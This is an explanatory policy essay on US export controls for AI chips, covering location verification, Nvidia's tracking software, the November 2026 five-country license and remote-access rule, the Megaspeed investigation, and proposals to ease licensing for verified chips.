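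In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before any legislation. In March 2026 the association called the mandates "untested" and "potentially infeasible". "Untested" is largely fair, given how few AI chips the published trials covered, but "potentially infeasible" is harder to defend. According to the Center for AI Safety, Nvidia itself has called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". The Foundation for American Innovation reports that a small team of generalist programmers built the H100 demonstration in a few weeks. The demonstration shows that a chip is easy to locate when its owner cooperates, but it doesn't test the system against a determined smuggler.

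Trade groups have also said that the technology needs validation "at a global deployment scale" first. The Center for AI Safety calls this a catch-22, because nobody can validate a system at global scale without deploying it. CSET suggests a solution. Companies would at first choose their own methods, and after a testing period BIS could require the ones that worked best or continue to allow a choice. The later drafts would let Commerce do this.

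As for lost sales, buyers who disliked tracking would need another supplier. The Center for AI Safety says that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, can make only about 200,000 AI chips a year, while estimated Chinese demand for the H20 alone was 1.8 million. On those figures, Huawei would have few chips left to export. That may soon change, because Transformer reported in 2025 that China was trying to triple its output of AI chips in 2026.

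Many buyers may also accept tracking if it gets them chips sooner. Richard Rudometkin is a vice president at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that resells Nvidia products and has a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that the company would adopt Nvidia's tracking software "by all means" if this helped win approval for sales. The tracked chips would be his customers', though, so his answer is better evidence of the value of approval than of how customers feel about tracking.

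### Nvidia's change of position

Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." That December the company announced Fleet Intelligence, which was optional software at the time. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but wouldn't discuss whether it could prevent smuggling.

On November 12, 2026, MIT Technology Review published Foster's account of Nvidia privately assuring him that chip tracking was feasible. The magazine noted that these assurances went further than anything Nvidia had said publicly, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Foster didn't claim that Nvidia had endorsed the bill that would require such a system.

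On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence. This is a substantial change from August 2025, when Reber defended software that customers could choose to use. These customers will still know about the software, but they must now agree to it to do business with Nvidia. Nvidia also said it would continue checking at customers' sites that products remained where they were allowed to be.

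Huang acknowledged the smuggling at the Senate hearing three days later. In his written testimony for the hearing, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He promised to share information with the government and said that Nvidia's responsibility was to comply with whatever policy the government set.

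The written testimony doesn't mention the Chip Security Act, which would legally require location checks for exported chips. Nvidia doesn't appear to have publicly endorsed that bill, though it now supports tracking as a condition it sets for some of its own customers. On November 30, Nvidia asked Congress for a different law, which would give Commerce explicit authority for its new remote access rules. Those rules are meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power on restricted chips in other countries, and they include the new license requirement for five countries.

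The difference matters because Nvidia can change its own program at any time. It decides which customers must take part and what happens when a chip fails a check. Under the June amendment, Commerce would make those decisions, and breaking its rules would violate export control law. At the December hearing, Scott asked whether American companies could be trusted with such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

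## Could tracking replace licensing rules for whole countries?

A license requirement makes officials examine a buyer before the chips leave the seller, while location verification shows where the chips are afterward. The US has required licenses for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil since November 19, 2026. Tracking can no longer prevent that rule, but it could give the government grounds to relax it.

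### From the Diffusion Rule to five countries

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners faced few limits, while exports to China and other arms-embargoed countries stayed blocked. Most other countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, fell in between. According to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, each middle-tier country had a quota of about 50,000 high-end GPUs, which it could double by giving the US government certain assurances.

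In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and US allies had protested against it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Two months later Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had drafted a much narrower rule, with license requirements for Malaysia and Thailand. The administration did not issue it at the time.

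BIS released the five-country rule 16 months after that, on November 16, 2026. Four days earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over an affair with Alice Huang, who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud under investigation for possible diversion. Nvidia's board brought him back the week after the rule came out. The press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS, which has to process the resulting license applications, to issue it.

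### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the five countries as presenting "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Anyone who exports or reexports advanced chips to these countries, or transfers chips to a new user within one, now needs a license. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries.

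Chips for companies that are headquartered in the US or have an American parent are exempt from licensing if the required reports are filed. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Johor without a license, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one.

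The rule also limits remote access, which means renting computing power from chips that stay in another country. BIS guidance reported by Quartz (2026) confirmed that Chinese companies have needed a license since 2023 to obtain these chips anywhere outside the US, even through a foreign subsidiary. But BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing cloud computing is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it needed a license to buy there. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS power over such rentals, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but the bill has not become law.

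The November rule gets at rentals through the hardware. A supplier needs a license for chips going anywhere in the world if it knows that they will be used in a data center supplying "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). To calculate a chip's TPP, regulators multiply the operations it can perform per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the threshold corresponds to

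12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 760 H100s.

That is about 95 standard eight-GPU servers. The chips alone would cost about $19 million, at the price of $25,000 each that Burga's figures imply. Leading AI companies train their models on many times as many chips, so the limit would seriously constrain a Chinese developer that relied on one rented site.

The control also applies when a data center starts serving Chinese customers after it has received its chips. Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. BIS will decide on applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products. But the same GPUs can train language models, so enforcing this exemption requires some knowledge of what the customer is running.

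Neither the rule's summary nor its outline of the new controls mentions location verification. A Malaysian buyer who agrees to have every chip pinged apparently still has to apply for a license, though BIS could consider the agreement when deciding on the application.

### Four ways around the controls

| Route | Licensing rules | Location verification |
|---|---|---|
| A shell company in Malaysia buys chips and sends them to China | Could prevent it, if BIS sees through the application | Could reveal it afterward |
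| A Malaysian data center rents its chips to a Chinese company | Could prevent it above about 760 H100s | Neither prevents nor reveals it |
| Someone diverts chips exported before any mandate | Unlikely to prevent or reveal it | Unlikely to reveal it unless the owner cooperates |
| Chips stop reporting their location | Neither prevents nor reveals it, unless the license requires reports | Reveals that they have stopped, but not where they are |

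Only licensing can stop a shell company before it gets the chips, but BIS mostly sees documents, and shell companies are set up to produce convincing ones. Smugglers can also move to countries that aren't on the list. The November rule leaves out India and the Philippines, which Burga lists as likely diversion hotspots. The exemption for American companies also gives smugglers a reason to set up their front company in the US. A ping would help in all these cases because it checks the chip's location rather than the buyer's claims.

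Tracking can't help against rentals, because pings don't show who is using a chip. The new remote access control can, but according to Morrison Foerster, its threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked" ones, meaning facilities networked to operate as a unit. Ten unlinked sites could apparently each rent out 700 H100s to Chinese companies without reaching it. It would be difficult to train one model across such sites, but not to run copies of a finished model on them. To detect this, BIS would need something like the audits of cloud companies that Avellar and Grunewald propose.

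Neither tool does much about chips that are already abroad, and both come too late for those that have reached China. The new rule requires a license to transfer the chips to a new owner within the five countries, and the Chip Security Act would add its own requirement for the same transfers. Both depend on the holder disclosing the transfer. The remote access control is somewhat stronger because it applies to whoever has the chips now, even if they had no part in the original sale.

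Burga argues that chips which go offline would still help BIS, because it could focus on those and worry less about the rest. This works if chips rarely go offline. At the replacement rate of about 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, an honest owner of 10,000 chips would lose about 45 a year, so an inspector could ignore a few offline chips but not 500 in a week. A smuggler could pass off diverted chips as ordinary failures, but only a few dozen a year. Under licensing, BIS could also penalize the owner by refusing the next application, or make regular replies from the chips a condition of the license.

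### The Megaspeed case

Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023. Nvidia gave the company its approval within four days, and Megaspeed later became the chipmaker's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to a Bloomberg story in Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Under a license requirement, an official would at least have reviewed the large orders this new company was placing.

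The firmest public findings come from *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), by Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs. Companies under investigation bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. Police investigated whether the servers had then gone to another destination, contrary to declarations made in Singapore, but the ministry doesn't say that they had. In February 2026 police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offenses over the declarations, but gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information about her role. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

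American officials have not found diversion either. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said Commerce began investigating in 2024 and sent agents to inspect Megaspeed in June 2025, after which the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation. They promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". No charges against the company had been reported by November 11, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

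BIS then added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, and will presume that any license application involving them should be denied. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state in the listing that a diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

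Bloomberg also reported that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang, but the link alone doesn't show that Megaspeed supplied the chips. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that some US officials suspect Huang of ties to Chinese intelligence, an allegation Beijing rejects. Even if she had such ties, that wouldn't show where the servers went.

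Internal records suggest that at least part of Megaspeed's business was renting out computing power. Reuters reviewed 110 entries worth about $13.3 billion, though the total includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions. According to its report, published in The Straits Times as *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), a Singapore company owned by Alibaba appears repeatedly as a customer for computing services, under an agreement running to March 2028. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, recorded an order for 2,362 H100 servers. At eight GPUs per server, this would be almost 19,000 chips, about 25 times the new remote access threshold. Reuters could not establish which deals went through, who used all the equipment or whether the companies obtained any licenses they needed.

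If the servers left Malaysia, regular pings could have revealed it within days, whereas Singapore's police spent at least a year investigating whether they had. However, many of the servers on order contained Hopper chips, which Nvidia's own software can't attest. If the servers stayed in Malaysia and ran workloads for Alibaba, pings would have shown nothing wrong. It is disputed whether such an arrangement was lawful before November 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable".

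The records also raise a question about relying on Nvidia to police its customers. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. The next month, Speedmatrix recorded an $804 million order for Blackwell modules from a server supplier in California. If the supplier delivered them, the ban failed to keep Nvidia's newest chips from the company.

The Entity List has had a quicker effect. DayOne, a data center company, cut ties with Speedmatrix after the listing, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). Any servers that Speedmatrix kept with DayOne will have to move, and it would be useful to know where they go.

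### Delays, staff and foreign governments

Licensing is expensive for honest buyers mainly because they have to wait. Internal Megaspeed records reviewed by Reuters include a seven-year, $897 million agreement for data center capacity in Malaysia, which averages more than $10 million a month. A legitimate company with a similar lease could pay that much for unused capacity each month its chips were late. Answering location pings would cost it very little by comparison.

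BIS would bear much of the burden too. Burga describes the agency as "chronically underfunded and understaffed" and says that an earlier procedure requiring it to review individual shipments proved cumbersome for both sides. Tracking also needs staff to investigate chips that don't respond, but it lets the agency spend most of its time on suspicious cases, whereas a country rule requires an application from every buyer that isn't exempt.

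Tracking and licensing both work better with help from the governments concerned. Singapore says it "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", but it does prosecute people who lie to its authorities or to suppliers. Between February 2025 and July 2026, it charged four individuals and four companies with offenses including fraud over server purchases. Location records could help in such cases by showing that a declared destination was false. Singapore also complains that Super Micro, which supplied servers relevant to the Megaspeed investigation, gave police limited help, and that repeated requests to US authorities produced little.

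Malaysia went further in July 2025, shortly after news of the draft US rule, by requiring a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance AI chips of US origin, with at least 30 days' notice to the authorities. Unlike Singapore, Malaysia can treat an undeclared onward shipment of these chips as a breach of its own permit rule. Smugglers are unlikely to apply for the permit, but Malaysian officials have a clearer basis for seizing the chips and prosecuting.

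This did not keep Malaysia off the American list in 2026. The rule's summary lists import restrictions and tighter export controls as possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, but includes no matching reward for those that police their own trade. Thailand, the other target of the 2025 draft, also has projects at stake. Megaspeed's Thai unit had planned to install 85 racks of Blackwell servers in Bangkok. If location verification could earn a country easier access to chips, its government would have more reason to cooperate.

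### Easier licensing for verified chips

Few people openly argue that tracking should replace country rules. The sponsors of the Chip Security Act come closest with their hope for "increased flexibility", but their bill doesn't lift any license requirement. Cotton, its Senate sponsor, also backs the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, so he evidently doesn't think tracking is enough. The Semiconductor Industry Association comes closest to opposing both approaches, since it has criticized both the Diffusion Rule and the tracking mandates. Nvidia used to hold a similar position, but it now tracks some customers itself and has asked Congress to support the November rule.

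Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes combining tracking with country-based licensing rules. He wrote it while the Diffusion Rule let a company in a middle-tier country receive up to 1,700 H100s a year without a license. A smuggler could set up several shell companies, each with its own allowance. Burga would have cut the allowance to 200 in places at high risk of diversion, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and kept the full 1,700 only for chips with a "High Security" certification.

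To qualify, a chip would have to either let BIS and the exporter check regularly that it hadn't moved to a forbidden destination, or have features that made it much less useful for activities such as training powerful models. It would also have to be hard to tamper with. BIS would certify each chip model once instead of reviewing every shipment, and the chip company would have to prove that the protections worked.

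The proposal tightens the rules for ordinary chips and leaves them unchanged for certified ones. If someone defeated the location check, controls would be no weaker than before. Excusing verified chips from the November rule would be riskier, because a successful forger would escape a license review that now applies. Burga accepts that other versions could loosen controls overall, but only for allied or neutral countries. He rules out using the chips' security features to justify selling them to China, since a state could put far more effort into defeating those features.

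The 2025 Diffusion Rule is a precedent for making approval depend on location verification. To gain National Validated End User status, a data center operator had to be able to verify that its chips had not left the approved country, and BIS named ping-based verification as one possible method. Officials were therefore willing to write such a condition, but BIS never enforced the rule, so the precedent doesn't show whether operators could meet it.

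Burga also cites a 2016 change that exempted sensitive data from export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a set standard. Major cloud providers adopted the standard and now advertise it. The comparison is only partly convincing because chip smugglers, unlike companies encrypting their own data, have a reason to defeat the tracking.

Under the November rule, BIS could apply the same idea by waiving the five-country license for verified chips, or by deciding license applications for them faster. It would have to keep the remote access control, which covers the only route in the table that pings can't detect. That control already applies worldwide, so keeping it wouldn't require a list of suspect countries. BIS could begin with small orders and raise the limit as it learned how often the checks failed. It is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027.
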